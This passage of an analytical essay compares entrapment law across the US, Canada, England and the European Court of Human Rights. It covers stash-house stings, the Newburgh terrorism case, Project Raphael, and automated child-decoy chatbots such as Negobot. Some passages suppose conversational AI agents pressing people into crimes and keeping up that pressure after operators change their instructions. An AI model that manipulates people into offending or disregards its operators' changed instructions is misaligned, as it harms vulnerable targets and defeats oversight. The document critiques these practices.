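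The government's expert, Max Schanzenbach, a lawyer and economist at Northwestern University, criticized both sides of the comparison. A past conviction did not show that a person was available to ATF's informants or willing to rob a stash house. His stronger objection was that ATF had not picked most of the 94 defendants. Informants had led it to the initial targets, who then recruited friends and relatives. ATF agents never met 32 of the defendants before the day of the arrests, and another 14 came from two cases that the FBI had started. Friends tend to resemble each other, so selecting a crew of five is much closer to making one choice than five. When Schanzenbach relaxed Fagan's assumption that ATF had made 94 independent choices, the results no longer supported an inference of discrimination.

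Nine judges heard the two experts together in December 2017. The next year, Chief Judge Castillo accepted the criticism about independent choices, but he required clear evidence of discrimination and did not find it. He denied the motions "reluctantly" and wrote that the justice system should not tolerate false stash-house cases in 2018. A petition update, *Stop "Reverse-Sting" Operations*, reported that prosecutors offered favourable pleas, which led to "extraordinary sentencing outcomes" for the defendants, and that the authorities stopped bringing such cases in Chicago but continued elsewhere. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Judge Tears Into ATF's Life-Wrecking, Discriminatory Stash House Stings* (2018) reported that the Ninth Circuit had made it easier for defendants in these stings to obtain the government records they need to argue selective enforcement.

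Schanzenbach's point about the crews is sound, but it doesn't explain whom the informants chose. An informant offers the robbery to people he knows, and they may be very different from the city's violent offenders. ATF could have followed its written criteria in every case and still approached a very skewed group. Neither expert was asked how many of the 94 would have robbed anyone without the sting, and even a perfectly representative group could include many who would not have.

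### Invented cocaine, real years

Federal law sets a minimum sentence of ten years for conspiring to distribute five kilograms of cocaine or more. The courier in Mayfield's case said that the stash house usually held 20 to 30 kilograms. Another Chicago crew was told eight to ten. In *United States v. Cortes*, a case from the western states, Judge Silverman (2014) described a plan to steal 100 kilograms. The defendant was convicted of a conspiracy involving five kilograms or more, but the appeals court ordered a new trial. The quantities in all three cases were above the threshold. The minimum for four kilograms would have been five years, and the agent could have named that amount just as easily.

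Prior convictions can raise the minimum further. One defendant elsewhere received 264 months after the imaginary cocaine triggered a 20-year minimum. The script also calls for the crew to bring guns, which can add more years.

Punishing by weight makes some sense in an ordinary undercover purchase. If an agent asks for a kilogram and the seller produces it the same afternoon, the seller has a supplier and probably a business. Hay (2005), in *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment*, notes that police also persuade targets to deal in larger quantities than they had planned, to trigger a longer sentence. Even then, the target has to find the drugs. A man who agrees to rob a stash house doesn't have to find anything, and stealing thirty kilograms takes him little more effort than stealing four. The invented amount therefore reveals almost nothing about how dangerous he is. A larger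 amount also makes the robbery more tempting, so the same detail can help cause the crime and lengthen the punishment for it.

### Eleven months in Newburgh

Shahed Hussain, a Pakistani who had received asylum in the United States, was convicted of fraud in 2003 over his work as a translator at a motor vehicles office. To avoid deportation, he agreed to help the FBI, and he later became a paid informant. By June 2008 he was attending a mosque in Newburgh on the FBI's instructions, posing as a wealthy businessman and using a house fitted with hidden cameras. The FBI apparently had no particular person in mind when it sent him to "locate disaffected Muslims who might be harboring terrorist designs", as the trial judge, Colleen McMahon, described his job.

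The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013) sets out what followed. James Cromitie, 42, worked nights at a Walmart for less than 14,000 dollars a year and had convictions for petty drug offences. He walked up to Hussain in the mosque's car park and introduced himself. According to Hussain, Cromitie said during the drive home that he wanted to die like a martyr and to "do something to America". Hussain told him that military planes carrying weapons to Afghanistan and Iraq flew from a nearby airport. There is no recording of this conversation.

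After more such talk, the FBI told Hussain to pose as a representative of Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani terrorist group. Cromitie said he would like to join. On recordings from the autumn, he expressed hatred of Jews, said he would like to "get a synagogue", and claimed to have bombed a police station in 1994. He also boasted of stealing three guns from Walmart. In December Hussain said, "Let's pick a target", and Cromitie named Stewart Airport, whose military flights Hussain had described to him in June.

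Hussain then spent more than eight weeks in Pakistan. When he came back in February 2009 and asked whether Cromitie still wanted to go ahead, Cromitie said he was thinking about it. He had "just dropped everything" while Hussain was away. The next day Hussain bought him a camera and drove him to the airport to take photographs. Cromitie said he was leaving for North Carolina, and did not respond to Hussain's calls for six weeks.

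On 5 April Cromitie phoned Hussain. He had lost his job and said he had to make some money. Hussain replied that he could make Cromitie $250,000, as he had told him before, but that Cromitie didn't want it. Cromitie asked him to come over. Two days later they were discussing lookouts, and by the end of the month Cromitie and a recruit, David Williams, had brought in Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen. Hussain showed the men how to use fake bombs and fake Stinger missiles that the FBI had supplied. On 20 May Cromitie placed the bombs in cars outside two synagogues in the Bronx, and agents arrested all four men.

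The two interruptions are the best evidence in the case of what Cromitie would have done alone. He dropped the plan during the first, and during the second he avoided Hussain, who kept bringing it up, until he needed money. The breaks lasted more than three months in total, and he apparently did nothing towards an attack in that time. This does not prove that he would never have acted alone, since he may have been waiting for Hussain's contacts and equipment.

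The Seventh Circuit issued its list of inducements the following year, and the list never bound the courts in New York. It is still a convenient way to compare the two informants.

| Conduct on the *Mayfield* list | Potts, by Mayfield's account | Hussain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated persuasion or harassment | Daily approaches at work, over several weeks | Eleven months of contact with two long breaks |
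| Fraudulent representations | A truck supposedly bought with robbery money | A supposed link to a terrorist group |
| Threats or coercive tactics | A hint that a gang might collect the debt | None, in the trial judge's view |
| Unusual rewards | None, as the robbery was typical of its kind | 250,000 dollars, a barber shop, a BMW and a family holiday |
| Pleas based on need, sympathy or friendship | Mayfield's family, and their shared past as felons | Professions of brotherly love, and appeals to religion |

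### Two judges against one

After eight days of deliberation, a jury convicted all four men, and McMahon imposed the mandatory minimum of 25 years. On appeal, the judges agreed that Hussain had induced Cromitie. In New York, the prosecution could prove predisposition in three ways: by showing that the defendant had committed similar crimes, had accepted promptly, or had an "already formed design" to commit the crime. Cromitie had not committed similar crimes or accepted promptly, so the prosecution had to show that he already had such a design.

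Judge Newman, writing for himself and one colleague, held that for an offence as varied as terrorism, a "rather generalized idea or intent" to harm the United States is enough. He argued that real recruits arrive willing, and the organisation gives them a target and a plan. He read Cromitie's later statements as explaining what Cromitie had meant at the first meeting. His best evidence was a November recording in which Cromitie told Hussain, "It wasn't you who was talking to me, I talked to you about it."

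Chief Judge Jacobs (2013), in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, dissented only in Cromitie's case. He wrote that an idea that is still general is not a formed design, and that entrapment consists of turning such an idea into action. Most people with a grievance never act on it. Cromitie had also said he had wanted to attack America since he was seven. Jacobs replied, "When I was seven, I wanted to be a fireman." Cromitie made his statements about particular targets months into the operation, in answer to Hussain's questions.

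Jacobs's argument is stronger. If a general wish to do harm counts as a design, the prosecution can satisfy the test with angry talk, and an informant who encourages such talk for months will hear a lot of it. Newman cited the choice of Stewart Airport as evidence of Cromitie's own thinking and said that only the words "Let's pick a target" had preceded it. He did not mention in that passage that Hussain had talked about the airport's military flights when he first met Cromitie. The November recording supports Hussain's account of that meeting by showing that Cromitie started the conversation, but it does not show that he would have started a plot.

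Boasting makes both men's claims about past crimes hard to trust. Mayfield claimed experience as a robber that he later said he didn't have. A Walmart manager testified that Cromitie's store had stopped selling long guns before he claimed to have stolen guns there, though Cromitie had spoken of handguns. A man who wants to impress a supposed gangster or terrorist has reason to exaggerate, so a person or AI agent playing such a role will draw out false confessions of past crimes along with true ones.

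All three appeal judges agreed that the other defendants were not entrapped, because they had joined within days of hearing about the plot. Newman conceded in a footnote that a man who agrees promptly may have long wanted to commit such a crime or may never have thought of it before. The law treats both men as predisposed, but they differ a good deal under the causal question that *Hollingsworth* raised. Without the sting, Cromitie would have had no missiles to tell his recruits about, and nobody produced evidence that a real terrorist group was recruiting lookouts in Newburgh.

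The missiles also determined the men's sentence, because conspiring to use anti-aircraft missiles carries a 25-year minimum. McMahon found that the government had introduced them "for the sole purpose" of exposing the men to that minimum. The Second Circuit saw nothing improper in testing how far the men would go. It also noted that the planned attacks on the synagogues could have justified a life sentence, and that McMahon had told Cromitie she would not have given him less than 25 years in any case.

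McMahon later changed her mind. In July 2023 she ordered the early release of Onta Williams, David Williams and Payen, and wrote that the real lead conspirator had been the United States. She ordered Cromitie's release in January 2024. The orders shortened the sentences but left the men convicted of a plot that she had said, at sentencing, would not have existed without the government.

### The case for such stings

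The government defends terrorism stings by arguing that waiting risks a bombing that cannot be undone, whereas a thief who escapes can be caught next time. Newman wrote that once the FBI had heard Cromitie's remarks, its agents would have been derelict not to test him, and that they did not have to leave him at large until a real terrorist turned up with real missiles. He also rejected the claim that the 250,000 dollars was excessive, because the defendants had not shown that commissioning such an attack would normally cost less.

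Hay also argues that stings, besides identifying offenders, deter people who were never targets, because anyone looking for a bomb supplier has to fear that the supplier works for the police. That benefit does not depend on whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Relying on this argument alone is therefore dangerous, because convicting harmless people might deter others just as well.

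The argument from waiting is strong when a real recruiter is likely to appear, but it is weak for Cromitie, whom Jacobs described as comically incompetent. He could not work out how to assemble the fake bombs, failed to open the boot of one of the cars, and forgot to switch a bomb on. McMahon was convinced that if the FBI had just watched him, nothing like the events of 20 May would have happened. Surveillance would have taken resources, and she could have been wrong, but it was an alternative to both running a sting and doing nothing.

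Courts rarely acted on such doubts. When Laguardia wrote about the Newburgh case in a law review, the entrapment defence had never succeeded in a terrorism prosecution. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) coded terrorism prosecutions since September 2001 for signs of entrapment, such as a plot that the government had proposed. They found that such signs were common in cases involving informants or undercover agents. This method can show that Newburgh was not an isolated case, and it does not depend on whether a defence lawyer raised entrapment or a jury accepted it. But it records only what investigators did, so it cannot establish how the defendants would otherwise have behaved. It also relies on court files and news reports, which preserve few details of the conversations behind a case that ends in a quick guilty plea.

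### Paid informants and optimised agents

Potts supplemented his wages with ATF money. Hussain earned 50,000 dollars as an informant and had first agreed to cooperate so that he could stay in the country. Sykes mentions another informant, whose agreement with the Drug Enforcement Administration gave him a quarter of the proceeds of his stings, which totalled more than 400,000 dollars. An informant on such terms earns little or nothing from a suspect who says no, but he can look for somebody else or ask again.

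Like Colquitt, Stevenson (2004), in *Entrapment and the Problem of Deterring Police Misconduct*, doubts that the prospect of an acquittal restrains the police. Officers may want evidence of another crime or information about a third person, which they can get even if the defendant is acquitted.

A conversational agent that operators have optimised for incriminating replies has a similar bias because, as in Daniel's case, only another message can turn a refusal into a success. But the agent does not want its reward the way Hussain wanted to avoid deportation. Training shapes its behaviour before it meets any suspect, and nobody pays it per arrest afterwards. An informant switched to a flat fee would immediately have less reason to press people, but a model that learned persistence in training may keep pressing after its operators change its instructions.

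Potts's habits also affected only the few people he met, whereas a flaw in one model affects everyone it talks to.

In other respects software is easier to control. Hussain testified that "250,000 dollars" had been a code word for the cost of the operation. The appeals court was able to find this false because a recorder had been running on 5 April. No recorder was running at the first meeting, though much of the case against Cromitie depended on it. A conversational agent's log would have covered that meeting too.

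Nobody could have sent Hussain back to meet a hundred similar men and offer money to only half of them, to see whether the money changed what they did. Researchers can run that kind of comparison with an AI agent, using volunteers, before the agent speaks to a suspect.

The jury learned about the pressure on Cromitie partly from Hussain, who testified that the FBI had told him to "go a little bit harder". A conversational agent might receive the same order as one line in its written instructions, which a defence lawyer could ask to see. If the agent had instead learned to apply pressure in training, no such line would exist, and the lawyer would need the records of what the developers had rewarded.

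## Project Raphael: police decoys online and the need for prior suspicion

The informants in Chicago and Newburgh approached people one at a time, but police in Ontario posted advertisements and waited for replies. Between 2014 and 2017, officers of the York Regional Police, just north of Toronto, posed as sellers of sex on a classified advertising site. Partway through each chat, they told the man who had replied that the seller was under age. The operation, called Project Raphael, led to the arrest of 104 men in 20 days online.

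In *R. v. Ramelson* (2022), one of the men argued before the Supreme Court of Canada that the police had entrapped him. They had no reason to suspect him of anything before he replied. *Jacobson* left open whether American police need grounds for suspicion before they write to somebody. Canadian police need such grounds before they offer anyone a chance to offend, but suspicion of a place can be enough. The Raphael appeals depended on whether part of a website can be such a place. The court decided four of them on the same day (Gorman, 2023, *Online Entrapment*) and ruled against all four men.

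### From the advertisement to the hotel room

Inspector Thai Truong had investigated the sexual exploitation of girls and women since 2008. Much of the trade had moved to the website Backpage, whose escort section carried hundreds of advertisements a night for the Toronto area. His force first looked for the sellers. In two weeks from December 2013, it identified 31 people on the York Region page who appeared to be juveniles, nine of whom were. The sellers the investigation came into contact with had started at an average age of 14.8. Selling sex is not itself illegal in Canada, so officers depended on the sellers' cooperation. Many were reluctant to cooperate because they feared their pimps or had no home to return to, so Truong turned to the buyers.

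The police advertisements gave the seller's age as 18, the lowest the site allowed, and copied the wording of real advertisements for the youngest sellers. When a man replied, an officer wrote back in the style of a teenager and agreed a transaction with him before revealing that the seller was under age. If the man carried on, the officer invited him to a hotel room, and the police arrested him when he arrived.

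Corey Ramelson answered one of these advertisements on 27 March 2017. It offered "Michelle", supposedly 18, and a young friend. The photographs, which did not show a face, were of an officer in her thirties wearing a T-shirt from a local high school. After 27 minutes of sporadic messages, when they had agreed on the transaction, the officer wrote that both girls were under 18, and three minutes later that they were 14. Ramelson accepted this each time, remarked that the girls in the photographs looked older, and came to the hotel. The trial court convicted him of three offences of communicating with or about a minor for sex.

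| Period | Age the decoy usually gave | Days online | Arrests | Arrests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 2016 | 15 | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 14 | 4 | 19 | 4.8 |

Truong divided the men who replied into three groups. Some wanted only adults, some were not looking for a minor but would accept one, and some were looking for a minor. He targeted the second and third groups, and said the only way to tell which group a man belonged to was to talk to him.

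That is a fair reason for having the conversations, but the police never counted them. The police described the number of replies as overwhelming, and most of the men seem to have broken off as soon as they learned the age. The 104 arrests could therefore represent a large or a very small share of the men who learned the age. The missing count also makes the table hard to interpret. Arrests per day rose when the decoy's age fell from 16 to 15, but that may be because more people saw the advertisements that year.

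### Suspicion of a person or of a place

The rule comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Mack* (1988). Police entrap a person if they offer him an opportunity to commit an offence without either reasonably suspecting that he is already engaged in crime or acting in a genuine inquiry. They also entrap him if they have good grounds for the offer but go further and induce the offence. The accused must prove entrapment on the balance of probabilities. If he succeeds, the judge stays the proceedings, which ends the prosecution without an acquittal. Judges should do this only in the clearest cases.

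The second way resembles the American objective test. According to a digest of the case, *Regina v Mack*, a judge assesses inducement by its likely effect on an average person not predisposed to the crime. The first way has no counterpart in the American tests, and under it even a polite, ordinary offer can be entrapment if the police had no grounds for making it.

Canadian judges call such offers random virtue testing, meaning that police give people the chance to commit a crime without prior grounds to suspect them. In *R. v. Ahmad* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that it forbids the practice because random offers intrude on people's privacy, expose them to temptation, and produce crimes that would not otherwise have happened, especially among vulnerable people. The court also reasoned that an officer free to act on a hunch may be acting on a racial stereotype without knowing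 it. The rule protects habitual offenders as well as the innocent, because the court refused to let a defendant's predisposition excuse improper police conduct.

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard because the police need to show only a reasonable possibility of crime, not a probability. But before making the offer, they must have objective facts that a judge can check. The rule is looser in some regulated trades. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *R. v. Clothier* (2011) allowed officials to send test shoppers to businesses at random if they acted in good faith and without discrimination.

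For a "genuine inquiry", which the judgments call a *bona fide* inquiry, the police must have both a genuine purpose of fighting crime and reasonable suspicion about a sufficiently precise place. In *R. v. Barnes* (1991), the place was a six-block area around the Granville Mall in Vancouver, where officers had evidence of heavy drug dealing. They could offer to buy drugs from anyone there, including people they knew nothing about.

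*Ahmad* extended this reasoning to telephones. Police had received unverified tips that two phone numbers belonged to drug dealers. In the first call, the officer used the name from the tip, which Ahmad did not deny, and asked whether Ahmad could help him out. Ahmad asked what he needed. In the second call, the officer asked Landon Williams for cocaine as soon as he had checked the name. All nine judges upheld Ahmad's conviction, but by five to four they restored the stay in Williams's case. Ahmad had supported the tip by responding to a dealer's slang before the officer asked him for drugs, while Williams had confirmed only his first name.

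The Supreme Court of Canada placed the offer at the point where the accused could commit the offence simply by answering "yes" to the officer. The dissenting judges compared this to "dancing on the head of a pin". They thought a reasonable observer would be bewildered to learn that one call was acceptable and the other an abuse of process.

The difference between the calls is small, but such a fine distinction is less of a problem for a conversational agent than for an officer improvising on the phone. The agent's operators could use software to hold back any message if answering "yes" to it would be a crime, and release it only after a person had found grounds for suspicion in the earlier replies.

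### When is a section of a website narrow enough?

A phone number usually reaches one person, and a website may reach thousands. The majority in *Ahmad* said that entire websites or social media platforms would rarely, if ever, be precise enough to support reasonable suspicion. It listed six factors for judges to consider:

- the seriousness of the crime;
- the time of day and the number of people and activities affected;
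- whether profiling, stereotypes or people's vulnerabilities influenced the choice of place;
- how much privacy people expect there;
- the importance of the space to free expression;
- whether less intrusive methods were available.

Justice de Sa, who tried Ramelson, first rejected his entrapment claim but changed his mind after *Ahmad*. He found that the great majority of activity in the escort section did not involve juveniles, and that nothing in an advertisement for an 18-year-old gave grounds to think that a man who answered it wanted someone younger. He called the late disclosure of the younger age a "bait and switch". The Ontario appeal court reversed him, and the case went to the Supreme Court of Canada. A British Columbia civil liberties group had warned that court in an earlier appeal, also about a website, that police could test the virtue of hundreds or thousands of innocent people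 unless the judges insisted on tightly defined online spaces (BCCLA, 2021).

In Ramelson's case, Justice Karakatsanis, writing for a unanimous court, held that how the police act in an online space may be as important as the boundaries of that space. She defined the space in this case as the type of advertisement in the York Region escort section that emphasised the seller's extreme youth. The police had good evidence of crime there. They had identified 85 juvenile sex workers between 2011 and 2016, and Truong had interviewed hundreds of people in the trade.

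The police's own advertisements posed a problem for this definition, because they did not exist until officers wrote them and so could not have aroused suspicion. Karakatsanis answered that they closely copied a type of advertisement that other people kept posting in the same section. This gives investigators a workable rule that a decoy should look like what is already there. A decoy that offered something much more tempting would no longer be based on the evidence.

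Karakatsanis also pointed out that nobody met the police by accident. A man had to open the escort section, choose an advertisement that hinted at youth, text the number and arrange an encounter, all before the officer mentioned an age. In *Barnes*, by contrast, officers could approach anyone on the street.

These steps reduced the number of people affected, but they did little to separate men looking for minors from men who were not. De Sa was right that someone looking for an 18-year-old, the stated age, would have taken every one of them. The hints may have put off some men who wanted to avoid minors, but only the reply after the officer disclosed the age really distinguished the two groups, and by then the officer had already made the offer.

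The Supreme Court of Canada inferred that the operation had affected many men who would not have offended independently, because so many left when told the decoy's age. The officers in *Barnes* had looked for people selling drugs, and few passers-by have drugs to sell, whereas the Raphael officers looked for willing buyers, a much larger group. Karakatsanis acknowledged that this made the operation more likely to catch men who would not have committed the offence on their own.

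Karakatsanis nevertheless accepted men who were merely indifferent to the seller's age as legitimate targets. Parliament had made it a crime to agree to such a meeting knowing the seller was a minor, whether or not the man had set out to find one. She gave heavy weight to the seriousness of the offences and the lack of other ways to investigate them, since the search for sellers had achieved little. These are strong reasons to run some operation of this kind, but they do not establish that the indifferent men would have agreed to meet a minor without one, and she did not claim that they did. A court can therefore find an operation lawful while accepting that it probably caused some of the offences.

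Ramelson also objected that the police suspected one offence and offered a more serious one. They had evidence of men seeking sellers under 18, but a decoy posing as a 14-year-old exposed him to charges concerning children under 16. The court required the offence offered to be rationally connected and proportionate to the suspected one. It found that this test was met because the offences had common elements, their mandatory minimum sentences differed by only six months, and the average age at which sellers started had been below 15. In the stash-house cases, by contrast, agents needed no basis for the weight of cocaine they invented.

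### England's "unexceptional opportunity"

In England, too, the remedy is normally a stay, and the defendant has to prove the abuse. But English courts do not always require prior suspicion. In the House of Lords' *R v Looseley* (2001), Lord Nicholls based the law on the principle that the state must not lure its citizens into crime and then prosecute them for it. He thought a useful guide was whether the police had merely given the defendant an "unexceptional opportunity" to offend. Plain-clothes officers do only that when they buy a can of lager from a shopkeeper who lacks the right licence, because they behave like any other customer.

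His example of the opposite was an officer who badgers a vulnerable addict for drugs, offering more and more money until the addict gives in. Marta's second, larger offer to Daniel comes close to this.

The Lords decided two cases together. The Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* reports that Looseley agreed a price with an undercover officer and supplied him with heroin on three occasions. His conviction stood. In the other case, officers sold the accused cheap contraband cigarettes before asking him for heroin, and the Lords upheld the stay of proceedings. The cigarettes gave him a reason to please his new suppliers that an ordinary heroin buyer would not have given him.

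An offer can be unexceptional even if police repeat it. Lord Hutton observed that a drug dealer will not volunteer drugs to a stranger, who may have to ask repeatedly before getting any. Prosecutors in *Sherman* had made much the same argument, but it failed because they had no other evidence that Sherman was a dealer.

In England, prior suspicion still counts as evidence that police acted in good faith. Lord Nicholls warned against "wholesale 'virtue-testing', without good reason", but he allowed that suspicion could centre on a place, such as a pub, and that random tests might be the only practical way to police some trades. In *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018), the English Court of Appeal added that a place must now include "an electronic locality, such as a chatline or website".

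Haroon Syed was a teenager in 2016 when he began messaging "Abu Yusuf", a persona played by Security Service officers. The contact lasted almost five months, and the schedule of messages ran to 876 entries. In the first conversation Syed asked whether Abu Yusuf could get "the gear", and he repeated the request every few days. He wanted a machine gun, then a bomb. He applied for a loan to pay for it, handed over 150 pounds and searched for crowded places in London. His lawyers presented a psychiatrist's report that described him as an easy target for recruitment, but the trial judge found that he had been "in the driving seat".

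The record shows Syed pursuing the officer, whereas in Newburgh Hussain pursued Cromitie. But the prosecution's record started on 13 April, and the defence argued that other people online had groomed Syed before then. The record was also incomplete after that date, because the recording of one 40-minute meeting lasted 40 seconds. A conversational agent's log would fill the later gaps, but the period before 13 April would be covered only if investigators also kept the conversations of any other persona they had used to bring Syed to Abu Yusuf.

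### The European Court of Human Rights

The court in Strasbourg hears complaints that European states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers had obtained drugs from a man who complained that they had incited him. He won because, as the Court of Appeal recounts, no judge had supervised the operation, the authorities had no good reason to suspect him, and he had no more drugs than the officers had asked for. The Strasbourg judges inferred that the officers had not investigated "in an essentially passive manner", and that without them the offence might never have happened.

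*Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) set out the method more fully. Judges examine whether there was objective suspicion that the person was involved in or predisposed to crime, whether the agents joined an offence already under way or started one, and whether they pressured the person. The authorities must be able to show good reasons for the operation.

*Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020) concerned people the police reach indirectly. An informant drew one man into a plan to import cocaine, and that man brought in others. The Strasbourg court held that incitement can extend to an accomplice who never met the informant, for instance if the police could foresee that the first man would look for help. It found a violation for the first man and one accomplice but not for another. It also held that a shorter sentence is not enough of a remedy for someone the police incited. By this reasoning, the recruits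 in Newburgh could at least have argued that Hussain had indirectly incited them too by pressuring Cromitie. The American judges mainly considered how quickly the recruits had agreed.

Strasbourg also differs on the burden of proof. The prosecution must disprove the accused's claim of incitement unless the claim is wholly improbable. The judges in *Syed* doubted that the Strasbourg cases were as clear about this as they seemed, and thought the two bodies of law otherwise hardly differed. The burden matters a great deal when records are missing. If nobody counted the men who left the chat, the gap counts against the accused in Canada but would count against the police under the Strasbourg rule. Karakatsanis suggested that police should consider keeping such data, with safeguards for privacy.

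### An agent that greets everyone

Suppose Daniel's forum has 5,000 members. Most discuss data security, and a few sell leaked files in one thread. The police have evidence only of those sales. The police run a conversational agent that sends every member a friendly greeting, chats for a while, and then asks whether they have customer records to sell. Some members say yes and send a file.

In Canada, the greeting alone would probably not be entrapment, since the majority in *Ahmad* let officers start a conversation before they had grounds for suspicion. The request for records offers a chance to commit a crime, so the agent needs those grounds before making it. The police have grounds to suspect the people who trade in the sales thread and could send them the request. Those grounds don't extend to the whole forum, which has lawful uses and thousands of innocent members, so a member who never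 visited the thread would have a good claim to a stay of proceedings. If the forum existed almost entirely to sell stolen data, the police might have grounds to send the request to all 5,000 members.

The operators might try to get round this by using the chat to find grounds against each member separately. *Ahmad* seems to allow it, and an agent that is good at drawing people out would find something to use against many of them. Daniel had only complained that any clerk could copy the database, which is some evidence that he could commit the offence but hardly any that he was already involved in one. His case would be harder to decide if the agent led him, after an hour of sympathetic talk, to joke about what the file might be worth. A judge would then have to read the whole chat to see whether Daniel or the agent had introduced the idea.

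An English judge would first consider the offer. A plain request at the usual price is unexceptional in the sales thread, where members receive such requests all the time. It is much less ordinary when sent privately to someone who has only ever discussed passwords, and sending it to 5,000 people looks like wholesale virtue testing. If the police had no good reason for including everyone, the judge would probably stay the prosecution. But English judges have more discretion than Canadian ones, and might let the case continue if the offence were very serious.

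The Strasbourg court would first consider the member's history. If he had been selling files before the greeting, the agent joined a crime already in progress. If he had not, the prosecution would have to show that the agent did not incite him by speaking first and raising the subject. Under *Syed*'s reading of the Strasbourg cases, suspicion of a website can replace suspicion of a person. That would help the police with people in the sales thread, but not with anyone else. If the member asked a colleague to export the file for him, the colleague might also have a claim.

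All three approaches would therefore probably protect members outside the sales thread, but they would protect an innocent person inside it less well. A curious clerk who opens the thread once and receives a plain offer has no strong claim under any of them, even if he would otherwise have closed the page and never returned.

### Do decoys behave as real targets do?

A decoy offers an ordinary opportunity only if real targets offer it too. The Raphael advertisements copied real ones, but the evidence that Karakatsanis relied on mainly concerned how many juveniles were on the site, not how often they told buyers their age. Sellers under 18 had to lie about their age to advertise, and they had reasons to keep lying, since the truth could drive away a customer or bring in the police. If most kept lying, a buyer on Backpage might harm a child without having to decide, as the men in the police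 chats did, whether to go ahead after being told her age. Some of the men who went ahead would have done so anyway, but others may never have faced that choice before.

The police were still right to disclose the age, because otherwise they could not have proved that a man knew it, and men who wanted only adults would have had no chance to leave. The timing is harder to defend, because the officer mentioned the age after the man had agreed to a transaction, when backing out meant giving up something he already expected. An earlier disclosure would have been a fairer test, though the site's rules prevented the police from putting the age in the advertisement.

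*Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders* (Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor, 2005) used a national survey of American police about arrests for internet sex crimes against minors in the year from July 2000. About a quarter of the arrests involved investigators posing as minors. Their personas matched real victims in age and sex. The men caught this way had somewhat less serious arrest histories than other online offenders but were about as likely to possess child pornography. Most pleaded guilty, and entrapment defences rarely seemed to succeed.

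The lighter criminal records may mean that stings catch offenders earlier in their careers, or that they draw in men who would otherwise not have offended. The findings on child pornography support the first explanation for some of the men. The survey cannot show which explanation fits the rest, because it covered only people the police had arrested, not those who left the chat. It also relied on investigators' accounts, and a persona that matches a real victim in age and sex may still behave quite differently in conversation.

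The conversations themselves are better evidence of behaviour. In 2017 Drouin and colleagues published a linguistic analysis of chat transcripts from undercover stings. Such transcripts can show who first mentions sex, who proposes a meeting, and how each side responds to hesitation. But one participant in a sting is a decoy, so the transcript cannot show how a child would have replied. Transcripts of offenders talking to real children could show this, but they are rare and rightly difficult to obtain.

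Decoys probably chat differently from real teenagers, because a decoy has to state an age clearly, keep the conversation going and get the suspect to a place where officers can arrest him. A frightened or bored teenager may change the subject or stop answering, and each silence gives the man a chance to drop the matter. A decoy who always replies removes those chances without saying anything that looks like pressure. A conversational agent trained on sting transcripts will learn to write like a police officer playing a child.

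## Negobot, Sweetie and LURE: three automated decoys

By 2012, researchers at the University of Deusto in Bilbao had used sting transcripts to build Negobot, a conversational agent that posed as a child in online chats. In 2013 the Dutch children's charity Terre des Hommes put an animated ten-year-old called Sweetie into chat rooms. At first a person wrote Sweetie's replies, and later software did. In 2025 a group of computer scientists presented LURE, a system in which a language model posed as a customer and talked to people who appeared to be selling illicit services.

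The risk that such a decoy will cause an offence depends on who writes first, what the decoy does when the other person hesitates, and who decides to report them. The designers of these systems made very different choices on all three points.

### Negobot's seven levels

In game theory, a game is any situation in which one player's best move depends on what the others do. *Negobot*, by Laorden, Galán-García and colleagues, describes a chat as a game between the agent and the person who has written to it. The agent tries to gather as much information as possible about whether he is a paedophile, without making him suspicious enough to leave. The paper assigns no payoffs and works out no equilibrium, so in practice the game consists of seven scripts and a rule for switching between them.

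| Level | Designers' label | What the other person has done | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Alleged paedophile | Scored high enough for the system to treat him as one | Gives him all the persona's private details and keeps him talking |
| +2 | Probably yes | Stayed interested as the topics became more private | Discusses sexual matters and lets him think he knows enough to blackmail the child |
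| +1 | Possibly yes | Asked about personal topics | Talks about music, clothes, family, alcohol and drugs |
| 0 | Start | Said nothing disturbing | Makes small talk and gives only a name, age, sex and home town |
| −1 | Possibly not | Lost interest | Asks for help with bullying or family trouble |
| −2 | Probably not | Tried to leave, less politely | Plays a neglected child who wants affection |
| −3 | Not a paedophile | Stopped answering | Offers sex in return for affection |

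Negobot never starts a conversation. Its persona's age is one of the few facts it gives at level 0, so a user can learn it much earlier than the men in Project Raphael did. A user who says nothing disturbing can stay at that level indefinitely.

However, the agent's appeals become stronger as he loses interest. It makes its most extreme offer to a person its designers have labelled as not a paedophile. They explain that many paedophiles try to hide. Some surely do, but anyone would also expect silence from an adult who has just discovered that he is talking to a child.

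After each message from him, the agent computes a score, f = α + β + γ, and uses it to raise his level, lower it or leave it unchanged. The first term, α, is the average level of his earlier conversations. The second, β, measures how closely his latest message resembles 377 stored chats from Perverted Justice, an American group whose volunteers posed as minors online. It gives more weight to chats that visitors to the group's website had rated as more repellent. The third, γ, depends on how often he writes. If β is above zero, γ is the number of his messages that passed a threshold of offensiveness, divided by the hours between his first message and his last.

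Three offensive messages in 15 minutes therefore give a γ of 12, while the same three spread over a day give 0.125. The score depends heavily on the pace of the chat, which the agent helps set.

The formula does not account for what the agent wrote. If a man stops answering, receives the offer at level −3 and responds to it, his response scores as highly as if he had raised the subject himself. Once he reaches level +2 he can never drop below it, so his level would not show a later change of heart, although the stored conversation would.

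All 377 chats were also with suspected offenders. The designers had no innocent chats for comparison, so they could not say how often ordinary flirting between adults would score as highly.

The Negobot paper describes two short, staged conversations. In one, a person asked explicit questions on request, and the level of suspicion rose. In the other, the person tried to end the chat as soon as he learned the persona's age. Negobot asked him why he was leaving, and after ten minutes of silence it tried to restart the conversation. Most of the men who answered the Raphael advertisements also seem to have left when they learned the age, and an agent built like Negobot would have tried to draw them back into conversation.

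### The entrapment objection

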